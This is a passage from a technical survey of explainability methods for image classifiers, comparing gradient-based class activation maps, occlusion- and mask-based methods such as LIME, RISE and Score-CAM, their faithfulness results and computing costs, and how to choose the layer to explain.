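| Grad-CAM | Average gradient of the feature map | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| HiResCAM | Gradient of the cell | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| LayerCAM | Gradient of the cell, if positive | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, weighted by activation | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of the positive gradients | 0.67, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
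| ShapleyCAM, applied to the logit | Average gradient, corrected by second derivatives | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Eigen-CAM | Share of the feature map in the layer's strongest pattern | 4, 0 | 0, 0 |

### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin designed HiResCAM to correct the averaging. It multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

$$m_k(x,y) = g_k(x,y)$$

If the last convolutional layer leads directly to one fully connected layer, the score for class $c$ is

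$$S_c = \sum_{x,y} \sum_k w_k^c(x,y)\, f_k(x,y) + b_c$$

and each gradient equals the corresponding weight. The inner sum is therefore the HiResCAM value of the cell before the ReLU, and these values add up to the score minus the bias. The ReLU then leaves exactly the cells that raise the score. This is gradient times input, applied to the last feature maps instead of the pixels.

The guarantee depends on the architecture and holds at the last convolutional layer of any CNN that ends in a single fully connected layer, with or without global average pooling before it. With the pooling, HiResCAM gives the same map as Grad-CAM at that layer, as in an ordinary ResNet. Draelos and Carin therefore compared the two methods on variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling.

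The guarantee does not hold for networks that end in several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, or for maps from earlier layers. HiResCAM still produces a map in these cases, but it has the weaknesses of gradient times input, such as saturation. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient method with a guarantee for every architecture, and for sensitive applications they recommend choosing a network that has one. Even then, the guarantee covers the cells of the coarse grid, not the pixels.

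On their two networks, the distance between HiResCAM and the locations used is zero for every class, but this follows from the proof and is not an independent measurement. In a more informative experiment, crowd workers compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 image-class pairs, with five workers answering each question. For most classes, they judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, workers chose the Grad-CAM map as more focused in 80% of answers and the HiResCAM map in 13%. Since HiResCAM is exact on this network, the Grad-CAM maps often made the classifier look more focused on the object than it was.

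### LayerCAM

LayerCAM also gives each cell its own multiplier, but sets negative gradients to zero first:

$$m_k(x,y) = \text{ReLU}\big(g_k(x,y)\big)$$

Its main purpose is to make usable maps from earlier layers, whose finer grids show more detail. It combines detailed maps from shallow layers with maps from deep layers, which carry more information about the class. Eshghi and colleagues describe it as one of the most influential methods for high-resolution maps, and list a mean IoU of 60.8% on the validation images and 61.4% on the test images of PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs with outlined objects. The task was to outline objects without training on outlines, so these figures measure localisation rather than faithfulness.

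Dropping the negative gradients makes no difference in the example, because the only cells with negative gradients contain zeros. It matters when evidence for and against the class falls in the same cell. Suppose two feature maps both have a value of 4 in a cell, with gradients of 1 and −0.5. The cell contributes 4 − 2 = 2 to the score, but LayerCAM gives it 4. With gradients of 1 and −1, the cell contributes nothing but still gets 4. LayerCAM can make this error even in networks with global average pooling, where Grad-CAM is exact.

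Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, argues that LayerCAM, Grad-CAM++ and similar methods often fail to separate locating an object from explaining a class score. One example shows maps for "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, on a picture of a cat and a dog. ResNet-18 gave this class the lowest probability. A good map should not highlight the animals, but methods that discard negative values before summing the feature maps can highlight them. Cai therefore recommends applying ReLU only after the sum, as Grad-CAM and HiResCAM do.

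### XGrad-CAM

XGrad-CAM keeps a single weight for each feature map but is designed to average the gradients better. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020) based the method on two requirements in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*. "Sensitivity" means that the total heat a feature map adds should equal the drop in the score when that feature map is set to zero. "Conservation" means that the heat in the final heatmap should add up to the score.

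No single set of weights generally satisfies both, so Fu and colleagues looked for weights that come close. They split the score as Srinivas and Fleuret did for pixels, into the sum of every activation times its gradient and a bias part. They found that this bias part is small for the last convolutional layers of five well-known CNNs, as is the effect that removing one feature map has on the gradients of the others. Ignoring both leaves the condition that a feature map's total heat should equal the sum of its activations times their gradients. The weight that achieves this is

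$$m_k = \frac{\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)\, g_k(x,y)}{\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)}$$

Each feature map's weight is an average of the gradients in which each cell counts in proportion to its activation. In the example, the three empty cells of the first feature map no longer count, so its weight is 1 instead of −0.5. The second feature map gets a weight of 0.5.

XGrad-CAM meets its two requirements much better than Grad-CAM. On VGG-16, the total heat in an XGrad-CAM map differed from the class score by 5% on average, compared with 30% for Grad-CAM, and the error in sensitivity was 9% compared with 31%. XGrad-CAM is only slightly better at finding pixels that affect the classification. When Fu and colleagues masked the hottest 20% of each image, the probability of the class fell by 49.1% on average with XGrad-CAM and 46.9% with Grad-CAM. Both methods took 0.021 seconds per image.

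Part of the reason may be that a method can get the total right but divide it wrongly among the cells. In the earlier example of Grad-CAM's averaging, a feature map had two active cells, each with a value of 3, and their gradients were 2 and −1. XGrad-CAM gives this map a weight of 0.5, so both cells get a value of 1.5. The total of 3 is right, but the cell that lowers the score looks as important as the one that raises it.

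The denominator can also cause problems if a feature map has negative values, as it can before the ReLU. Cai computed maps for ResNet-50 from the output of the last convolution, before normalisation and ReLU. With only the highlighted parts of each image as input, the probability of the class fell by 40.0% on average with XGrad-CAM and by 16.9% with Grad-CAM. Positive and negative activations that nearly cancel would make the denominator very small and the weight very large, which probably explains the difference.

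### Grad-CAM++

Grad-CAM++ was designed for pictures that contain several objects of the same class. A pattern that covers a large area can dominate a Grad-CAM map and leave a smaller instance of the object faint. Grad-CAM++ therefore replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

$$m_k = \sum_{x,y} a_k(x,y)\, \text{ReLU}\big(g_k(x,y)\big), \qquad a_k(x,y) = \frac{g_k(x,y)^2}{2\,g_k(x,y)^2 + g_k(x,y)^3 \sum_{u,v} f_k(u,v)}$$

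The squared and cubed gradients replace second and third derivatives. This works if the quantity being explained is the exponential of the logit, $e^{S_c}$, and the logit is locally linear. The second derivative of $e^{S_c}$ with respect to a cell is then $e^{S_c}$ times the squared gradient, and the third is $e^{S_c}$ times the cubed gradient. The common factor cancels, so the method requires only one backward pass.

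Where the gradient is positive, $a_k(x,y)$ simplifies to $1/(2 + g_k(x,y)\sum f_k)$. In the example, the first feature map has one positive gradient of 1 and a total activation of 4, so its weight is 1/(2 + 4), or about 0.17. The second feature map has two positive gradients, which each contribute 0.5/(2 + 2) = 0.125, so its weight is 0.25. The top left cell reappears, but its ratio to the bottom cells falls from 4:1 in the score to 4:3 in the map. This levelling helps the map cover several objects, but it misrepresents how much each contributed to the score.

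Grad-CAM++'s original evaluation reported better faithfulness and localisation than Grad-CAM, as well as greater trust among viewers. Fu and colleagues confirmed part of this when they found that masking the hottest areas of its maps lowered the probability by 49.4%, the largest drop among the four methods they compared. But they also combined the maps with guided backpropagation for 100 photographs, each showing objects of two classes, and asked five people which class was highlighted. The answers were right about 71% of the time for Grad-CAM, 70% for XGrad-CAM and only 31% for Grad-CAM++.

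The formula suggests that this happens because a Grad-CAM++ weight cannot be negative when activations are non-negative. A feature map that mostly lowers the "cat" score therefore still adds to the heatmap if a few of its gradients are positive. The masking test would hardly reveal this on ImageNet, where most photographs show a single class. Five viewers is a small sample, but the gap is large, and it concerns the purpose of a class activation map, which is to show the regions that support a particular class.

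### ShapleyCAM

Cai derives the weights from the Shapley value of game theory. A player's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score over every order in which the players can be added, as in the Shapley-Shubik method. Here each player is a position in the grid, together with its values in all the feature maps. An exact calculation would need the score for every subset of positions, and a 7×7 grid has more than 500 trillion subsets.

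Cai avoids this by approximating the score near the actual feature maps. If the approximation uses only gradients, a position's Shapley value is its activations times their gradients, which is the HiResCAM value. ShapleyCAM adds second derivatives, which describe how the gradients themselves change. With $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) and $f$ for all the activations in one list, the corrected gradient is

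$$\tilde{g} = g - \tfrac{1}{2} H f$$

and ShapleyCAM averages it over each feature map, as Grad-CAM does with the ordinary gradient. A variant, ShapleyCAM-H, keeps the corrected gradients separate for each cell.

For example, if the score is the product of two activations, 2 and 3, it equals 6 and the gradients are 3 and 2. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives 6 and 6, which add up to twice the score because each activation gets full credit for the product. The corrected gradients, 1.5 and 1, give 3 and 3, which add up to the score.

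In a ReLU network, however, the logit is linear near almost any image, so its second derivatives are zero and ShapleyCAM gives the same map as Grad-CAM. It therefore does not restore the top left cell in the earlier example. The correction still has an effect in Cai's experiments because Cai applies ShapleyCAM to the logit plus the logarithm of the class's probability, and softmax makes the second term nonlinear.

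ShapleyCAM improves only slightly on Grad-CAM. Cai tested 12 networks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images using ADCC, a score out of 100 that combines the drop in probability when only the highlighted parts remain, the amount of heat in the map, and how much the map changes when recomputed on those parts alone. For maps from the layer just before global average pooling (or VGG-16's equivalent), ShapleyCAM beat Grad-CAM on every network, by 0.05 to 0.15 points. On ResNet-50 it scored 78.77 and Grad-CAM 78.64, while random weights scored 48.77. The drop in probability was practically the same, at 13.85% and 13.84%, so the improvement came from maps that had slightly less heat and changed slightly less. ShapleyCAM took 40 minutes for the full set and Grad-CAM 30. The derivation is useful for showing what HiResCAM and Grad-CAM approximate, but these results give little practical reason to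 switch.

### Eigen-CAM

Eigen-CAM uses neither gradients nor a class score. *An Open API Architecture to Discover the Trustworthy Explanation of Cloud AI* (2024) describes its map as the first principal component of the activations. To compute it, one writes each feature map as a column of a matrix $A$, with one row for each position, and finds the list of weights $v$, of length 1, that makes the combined map as strong as possible:

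$$v = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \|Av\|, \qquad m_k = v_k$$

In the example, the squared values add up to 16 in the first feature map and 8 in the second, and the maps do not overlap. The first map therefore gets a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, so the bottom cells vanish. If those cells contained 3 instead of 2, the second sum would be 18, so the weights would swap and the top left cell would vanish instead. Neither outcome depends on the gradients.

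Eigen-CAM thus shows where the layer's strongest pattern of activity lies. It gives the same map for "dome" as for "palace", and replacing the final layer's weights with random ones would not change the map, so it can't explain why one class scored higher than another. This independence from the classifier is sometimes an advantage. Eshghi and colleagues note that the map remains usable when the classifier's fully connected layers fail, and they list gains in finding and outlining objects. Because Eigen-CAM uses a single component, it can also miss a second object. GFR-CAM, a later method, extracts several orthogonal components to reveal secondary objects or parts.

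### What the variants have improved

Cai's results for VGG-16 compare six of the methods on the same images. Average drop is the percentage by which the probability falls when the network is given only the highlighted parts. "Confidence rose" is the share of images for which the probability increased instead.

| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Confidence rose (higher is better) | ADCC (higher is better) |
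|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 72.39% | 4.64% | 46.40 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.67% | 29.99% | 78.14 |
| ShapleyCAM | 22.68% | 30.12% | 78.25 |
| HiResCAM | 25.07% | 27.72% | 78.39 |
| XGrad-CAM | 20.42% | 32.51% | 78.81 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 22.44% | 26.65% | 79.01 |
| LayerCAM | 22.47% | 27.18% | 79.60 |

(Cai lists LayerCAM under the name of a method that is equivalent to it on this layer.) All six methods do far better than random weights and score close to one another. XGrad-CAM does best on the two measures of confidence, and LayerCAM does best on ADCC. Grad-CAM is exact for the logit on ResNet-50, and there it beats both Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM on all three measures. So no method is best in general, and the ranking depends on both the network and the measure.

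Eshghi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a review of 57 methods published since 2016. They include only papers that create, refine, evaluate or analyse such maps. Most of the improvements they describe address particular weaknesses of Grad-CAM. Integrated Grad-CAM averages gradients along a path to reduce the effect of saturation, but requires more backward passes. Relevance-CAM takes its weights from layer-wise relevance propagation, which makes maps from shallow layers more reliable but dependent on the choice of propagation rule. LIFT-CAM estimates each feature map's contribution with DeepLIFT, which requires a reference for the activations. Augmented Grad-CAM combines maps from transformed copies of the image into a sharper map.

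Other methods in the review fall outside this family of formulas. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM measure the weights by running the network again with parts of the image or individual feature maps removed, and Finer-CAM changes the score to be explained. Methods that use a separate segmentation model can draw more accurate outlines, but the result partly reflects what that model has learned. Eshghi and colleagues find that no weighting rule combines causal faithfulness, high resolution, low computing requirements and applicability to every model.

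Published numbers are rarely comparable between papers, even when they seem to measure the same thing. Grad-CAM's average drop on VGG-16 is 22.67% in Cai's test but 46.56% in the original evaluation of Grad-CAM++, a far larger difference than any between the six methods in the table. Metrics with similar names can also need opposite readings. A low average drop is good because the highlighted area is kept, but Fu and colleagues report a "confidence drop" after masking that area, so a high value is good.

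Studies also differ in the class they explain. Cai uses the network's predicted label, while some earlier studies used the true label or only images the network classified correctly. Explaining the true label mixes the classifier's mistakes into the heatmap's score. Eshghi and colleagues also list differences between studies in layer, image size, threshold, post-processing and what replaces the removed pixels. They therefore compare methods only within a shared protocol, and even then, newer methods do not always do better. They propose that every paper report these choices on a short "evaluation card", along with the number of forward and backward passes and any outside model used to make the map.

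## Maps made by covering pixels or removing feature maps

Instead of relying on gradients, which describe only very small changes, one can cover part of a picture, run the network again and compare the scores. Methods that do this to the image use a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 (covered) and 1 (visible) for every pixel:

$$x_m = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot b$$

Here $x$ is the image and $b$ is the fill, a baseline such as a grey or blurred image that replaces the covered pixels. The methods differ in how they choose the masks and how they turn the scores into a heatmap. Most need only the network's output, so they can be used without access to the weights or gradients. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (Brunke, Agrawal and George, 2021) gives the example of carmakers, who have to check suppliers' models without that access.

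### A sliding patch

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, to test whether their network recognised the object or relied on its surroundings. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in layer 5 responded to text on the car, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. The region that produces the strongest activity can therefore differ from the region that most affects the class probability.

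The size of the patch limits what the map can show. Brunke and colleagues cite tests by Ancona and colleagues in which larger square patches gave less detailed maps. But a small patch can miss evidence that occurs twice. Suppose a picture shows two goldfish, and the score is 1 if at least one fish is visible and 0 otherwise. A patch that covers one fish at a time never changes the score, so the map is blank. A patch that covers both lowers the score to 0, but the result doesn't distinguish one fish from the other.

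### LIME: fitting a weighted sum to image segments

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) for any classifier, including text classifiers. For images, a segmentation algorithm first divides the picture into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. LIME then makes many copies of the picture, greys out a random combination of superpixels in each, and runs the network on all of them.

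A list $z$ of ones and zeros records which superpixels are visible in each version. LIME fits a weighted sum $g(z) = w_0 + \sum_j w_j z_j$ to the network's scores $f(z)$ by minimising

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $D(z)$ is the distance between the version and the original picture, so versions close to the original count more. The weight $w_j$ is the importance of superpixel $j$. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects a small number of superpixels, ten in the team's image example, and fits weights only for those.

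In the goldfish picture, suppose the three superpixels are the two fish and the water. If all eight combinations of visible and hidden superpixels count equally, each fish gets a weight of 0.5 and the water gets 0. Some of LIME's versions of the picture hide both fish, so LIME finds the evidence that the small patch missed.

Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a deliberately bad classifier on 20 photographs in which all of the wolves and none of the huskies stood in snow. When it labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow. However, the presence or absence of particular superpixels cannot explain some models, such as a classifier that labels pictures "retro" because of their sepia tone.

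The segmentation algorithm doesn't use the classifier, but it strongly affects the result. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compared several algorithms on biological images and found that the highlighted areas varied strongly. Quick-Shift, which LIME normally uses, agreed least with the areas a person had marked, and Compact-Watershed agreed most. This agreement measures localisation, but the variation is a problem regardless, because changing the segmentation doesn't change the classifier. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that LIME's superpixels are unsuitable for noisy images, partly hidden objects and many medical images, and lets users draw their own.

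The fill used to replace hidden pixels also affects the map. *LIMEtree* (2020) describes replacing each hidden superpixel with its own average colour. A patch of clear blue sky then looks almost the same whether it is hidden or not, so it gets a weight near zero even if the network relies on it.

### RISE: averaging random masks

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) avoids superpixels. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, generate each mask from a 7×7 grid in which every cell is visible with a probability of one half. They enlarge the grid with interpolation, which gives the mask soft edges, and shift it by a random number of pixels. The network then scores the image under $N$ such masks, and the value of pixel $u$ is

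$$R_c(u) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[m(u)]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_c(x_{m_i})\, m_i(u)$$

where $f_c$ is the probability of the class and $\mathbb{E}[m(u)]$ is the average visibility of the pixel. Apart from the soft edges, this is the average score over the masks that leave the pixel visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) also points out. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. Masking every pixel independently would require far more, and the resulting speckle could itself disturb the network.

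In one example from the RISE paper, ResNet50 predicted both "sheep" and "cow" for a photograph of sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, which suggests that the training data contained few black sheep.

The values in a RISE map are meaningful only relative to one another. In the goldfish example, a pixel on either fish gets a value of 1, while a pixel in the water gets 0.75 because at least one fish is visible in three quarters of the masks. Rescaling for display hides this background level, but random error in the estimate can then look like evidence. Petsiuk's team acknowledges that some maps are noisy for this reason, especially when objects vary in size.

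To measure how serious the problem is, Brunke and colleagues computed RISE maps for 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three independent sets of 32,768 masks each. The three maps agreed for only 389 photographs. They disagreed for a picture of several goldfish, but agreed when each cell's probability of being visible was lowered to 0.1. Suppose a picture has five fish and the classifier gives a full score whenever at least one is visible. At a probability of 0.5, some fish is visible in 97% of masks, so the map values for fish and water differ by only 0.03, compared with 0.59 at a probability of 0.1.

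The figure of 389 depends on how much disagreement between maps is allowed. Brunke's team set the limit at the most common distance between maps and confirmed it by eye, so a looser limit would have passed many more. Petsiuk's average test scores hardly changed between three runs, but a dataset average can be stable even when individual maps vary. A user can check a single map by recomputing it with new masks.

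Because RISE works the same way for every network, it can serve as a control. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compares RISE with methods that use a network's internals. If RISE is as faithful as those methods, access to the internals has brought no benefit.

### Masks found by optimisation

Instead of averaging over thousands of masks, one can search for a single informative one. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest area whose removal makes the class probability collapse:

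$$\min_m \; \lambda \sum_u \big(1 - m(u)\big) + f_c(x_m)$$

The first term penalises covering pixels and the second penalises a high probability. Gradient descent adjusts the mask, so this method needs the network's gradients as well as its output. Another version looks for the smallest area that is enough to keep the probability high.

The two versions can give very different maps for the same network. In the picture of two goldfish, the deletion mask has to cover both fish, while the preservation mask needs to keep only one. Both masks are correct, but someone who saw only the second might conclude that the network had not responded to the other fish.

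Without further constraints, the search tends to find masks that fool the network rather than remove evidence. One mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. Another, in a picture with a pole, left the pole alone and put sharp artefacts in the sky. Fong and Vedaldi therefore search on a 28×28 grid and enlarge the result eightfold, shift the mask by a few random pixels at each step, and penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring cells:

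$$\min_m \; \lambda_1 \sum_u \big(1 - m(u)\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_u |\nabla m(u)|^{\beta} + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(x_m^{\tau})\big]$$

Here $\nabla m$ is the difference between neighbouring mask values, $\beta$ is 3, and $\tau$ is the random shift. The search takes 300 steps.

The result is easy to verify by editing the picture. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon, and blurring the spoon lowered the label's probability more than blurring the jar of sauce did. Training pictures of chocolate sauce appear to contain more spoons than jars. In a photograph of a truck, another method had highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability from 0.717 to 0.850.

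The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are a weakness because they trade off quantities that have no common unit, and different values give different masks. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fix the visible area instead. For a fraction $a$ of the image, they look for the mask that maximises the logit:

$$m_a = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M},\ \text{area}(m) = a} S_c(x_m)$$

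"Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks" searches, at each of several fixed areas, for the mask that gives the highest class score when the pixels outside it are blurred. It defines the extremal perturbation as the smallest of these masks for which the partly blurred image scores at least as high as the full image.

To keep the mask to the chosen area, the method sorts the mask values and penalises their squared distance from a sorted list of zeros and ones, in which the fraction of ones equals that area. With four pixels and an area of one half, the list is (0, 0, 1, 1). A mask with the sorted values 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1 has a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.06.

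Smoothness comes from the set $\mathcal{M}$ of allowed masks. Each is built from a coarser mask $\bar{m}$ and a kernel $k$, a soft-edged disc with a value of 1 at its centre:

$$m(u) = \max_v k(u - v)\,\bar{m}(v)$$

Taking the maximum keeps a single visible point fully visible, whereas ordinary blurring would average it with its covered neighbours and leave it half covered. The maximum still prevents the mask from changing faster than the edge of the disc. In practice, the method uses a softened maximum, which is easier to optimise.

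For 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the area grew towards the chosen size. In a picture of a porcupine, about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image, presumably because the rest contained evidence for other classes. Fong and colleagues say that no smaller mask can score as high as the extremal one. This is true of the ideal mask by definition, but gradient descent may not find that mask, and the claim applies only to smooth masks. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) criticises the masks as extremely smooth, which makes them poorly suited to showing whether a network used a fine texture or a thin outline.

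Extremal perturbations also find objects slightly better than RISE. Fong and colleagues compared several methods in the pointing game on the PASCAL VOC photographs. With VGG-16, extremal perturbations scored 88.0%, RISE 86.9% and Grad-CAM 86.6%. With ResNet50, the winner-take-all method c-MWP scored 90.7%, Grad-CAM 90.4%, extremal perturbations 88.9% and RISE 86.4%. These differences are too small to justify the extra computation for someone who only wants to locate an object.

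### Score-CAM: feature maps as masks

The same idea can supply the weights of a class activation map. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, enlarge each feature map of a layer to the size of the image, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and multiply the image by it. The picture then remains visible only where that feature map was active. The network scores each masked picture, and softmax turns these scores into weights:

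$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad L_c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k\right)$$

Here $s_k$ is the score of the picture masked with feature map $k$, minus the score of a baseline image. (The baseline cancels out in the softmax, so it has no effect on the map.)

Wang and colleagues argue that gradients can rank feature maps wrongly. Of the three feature maps in their example, the one with the largest Grad-CAM weight raised the score least when they used it as a mask. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a Grad-CAM weight measures the effect per unit of activation. A barely active feature map can have a large weight and still contribute little.

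The map depends heavily on whether the score is a logit or a probability. With logits, a map for "tiger cat" also highlighted a dog in the picture, while probabilities separated the two animals. The team therefore recommends probabilities, although its published algorithm specifies the logit. Putting probabilities into the formula above makes the weights fairly similar. For example, three masked pictures with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 get weights of 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. Since probabilities differ by at most 1, no weight can be more than $e \approx 2.7$ times another. All the weights are also positive, so even a feature map that counts against the class adds to the heatmap.

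Score-CAM still did well in the team's tests with VGG-16. When the team kept only the highlighted half of the pixels in each of 2,000 pictures, the probability fell by an average of only 31.5% for Score-CAM, compared with 47.8% for Grad-CAM and 47.0% for RISE. Score-CAM may have an advantage in this test because it sets its weights in a similar way. On 500 pictures with a single marked object, 63.7% of Score-CAM's heat lay inside the object's box, compared with 48.1% for Grad-CAM and 36.3% for RISE. RISE's low figure may be partly due to the background level in its maps.

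### Ablation-CAM and Recipro-CAM

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, leave the image alone and set one feature map at a time to zero. The weight of the feature map is the resulting drop in the score, as a fraction of the original score:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{S_c - S_c^{(-k)}}{S_c}$$

In the earlier example where Grad-CAM hid the main evidence, the score was 6. Removing the first feature map lowers it by 4 and removing the second by 2, so the weights are 0.67 and 0.33. The map becomes

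$$0.67 \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 0.33 \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.67 & 0 \\ 0.67 & 0.67 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has the correct ratio of 4:1. But this is partly luck, because both feature maps have the same total activation. The drop already reflects how active a feature map is, and multiplying by the activations counts this a second time. If the second feature map contained 4s instead of 2s, its cells would contribute 2 each and the top left cell still 4, but Ablation-CAM would show all three as equal. Like a small patch, it can also miss duplicated evidence, in this case when two feature maps detect the same thing.

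Recipro-CAM masks positions instead of channels. According to *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (2023), the method keeps the values of all feature maps at one grid cell, sets the other cells to zero, and runs the rest of the network. The resulting class score becomes that cell's value in the map. In a network with global average pooling and no bias, the logit for a single cell equals that cell's contribution, so the result is the ordinary class activation map. In other networks, scoring each cell alone misses evidence that depends on several cells together.

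### Computing cost

The table shows how many times the network has to run to make one map of a 224×224-pixel image. The sliding patch is 64 pixels wide and moves eight pixels at a time, as in the comparison by Petsiuk and colleagues.

| Method | Runs for one map |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, part of 1 backward |
| Sliding patch | 441 forward |
| LIME | 1,000 to 5,000 forward |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 forward |
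| Meaningful perturbation | 300 forward and backward |
| Extremal perturbation, six areas | 9,600 forward and backward |
| Score-CAM, last layer of VGG-16 | 512 forward, one per channel |
| Ablation-CAM, last layer of VGG-16 | 512 through the final layers only |
| Recipro-CAM, last layer of VGG-16 | 196 through the final layers only |

ResNet50's last convolutional layer has 2,048 channels, each a 7×7 grid. Score-CAM therefore needs 2,048 runs for that layer, one per channel, while Recipro-CAM needs 49, one per grid cell.

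Few measured running times are available. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception network. Fu and colleagues later measured 0.021 seconds for Grad-CAM, on different hardware. Petsiuk and colleagues call RISE computationally heavy but don't report a time, and the Score-CAM paper doesn't report one either. The number of network runs is only a rough guide to time, because a graphics processor can score many masked images at once, while each step in optimising a mask has to wait for the previous one.

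### What to put in place of the covered pixels

The main objection to covering pixels is that it produces images unlike those the network was trained on. A score may fall because evidence is hidden or because the grey square itself is unusual. Covering pixels can also create new evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background, which a classifier may label as a balloon.

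Brunke and colleagues computed RISE maps for ResNet-50 with black, grey, white and blurred fills, and with the fill that becomes zero after preprocessing. They excluded photographs for which repeated runs disagreed, so that differences between fills would not be due to chance. In one photograph, the fill changed how many people the map highlighted. In another, the map highlighted a bird's left wing with one fill and its feet with another. They conclude that covering methods are unreliable and that nobody should use the current ones in practice. The examples show that the fill can change what a map highlights, but the paper gives no average difference between fills, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

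Other results suggest that the main areas of a map are more stable. Fong and Vedaldi found masks using blur, simplified them into plain shapes and applied them to 5,000 images with blur, noise or a constant colour. The class probability fell quickly with all three. They also replaced the sliding square with soft-edged blurred circles, which raised the method's score in the pointing game on a set of everyday photographs only from 44.5% to 45.4%. These results are compatible with Brunke's examples, because a map's hottest point can stay in place while the rest of the map changes.

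Blurring is the most common response to the objection. It avoids sharp edges, and Fong and Vedaldi found that constant colours and noise produced artefacts more easily than blurring did. But the blur has to be strong. Brunke and colleagues note that a network can still recognise a picture fully blurred with a standard deviation of 3 or 5 pixels, the values used in earlier studies, so they used 10. Blurring a small area may also have little effect, because a good classifier can infer the missing detail from the surroundings.

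A generative model can instead fill the gap with plausible content, such as grass where a dog stood. The result looks more like a training image, but the map now depends on two models. If only the dog's head is covered, the generative model may well draw a new head, and the score will barely fall even if the classifier relies on heads. Brunke's team did not test generated fills.

Removing feature maps avoids grey squares, but it can still give the final layers inputs unlike those in training. A zero in a single cell is normal after ReLU and means that the pattern is absent there. But the final layers are unlikely to have received a grid in which every cell but one is zero, as in Recipro-CAM, during training.

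## Choosing the layer and the output to explain

Making a class activation map requires choosing which layer supplies the feature maps and which output to explain. The usual choices are the last convolutional layer and the logit of the predicted class. These defaults are sensible but do not suit every question.

### Meaning against resolution

Late convolutional layers respond to object parts, while early ones respond to edges and textures that many classes share. But feature maps become coarser with depth, and the fully connected layers that follow the convolutional ones discard position. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore expected the last convolutional layers to offer the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail. To check, they made Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" at different depths of VGG-16 and AlexNet. Judging by eye from example images, they found that the maps located the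 cat progressively worse at shallower layers.

In residual networks with 200 layers, by contrast, most neighbouring layers gave similar maps, with larger changes where the network reduces its resolution. Maps from the last set of blocks located a cat and a dog correctly, but maps from earlier sets did not. Selvaraju's team saw similar trends with 18 and 50 layers. Neighbouring layers probably give similar maps because of skip connections. Each block adds a correction to the feature maps it receives, so much of their content carries over to the next block, whereas a downsampling step changes the spatial grid. The choice of layer within a set of blocks therefore matters little, but moving to an earlier set can change the map substantially.

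In a network with global average pooling, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer divides the logit exactly among spatial positions. Moving to an earlier layer also loses this property.

### A signal thinner than a grid cell

The last convolutional layer's grid is sometimes too coarse for the question. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (Imran, 2026) studies a CNN that searches radio telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial technology. Each recording is an image with time on one axis and 256 frequency channels (narrow slices of the radio spectrum) on the other. A typical signal is a line one or two channels wide.

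The network's final grid has 8×8 cells, so each cell covers 32 frequency channels. Imran considered this too coarse to locate such a line and used a 16×16 grid from an earlier layer, where each cell covers 16 channels. The line is still much thinner than a cell, but the finer grid shows its path better. For example, one type of test signal drifts by 60 channels during a recording, which is less than two cells on the coarse grid and almost four on the fine one.

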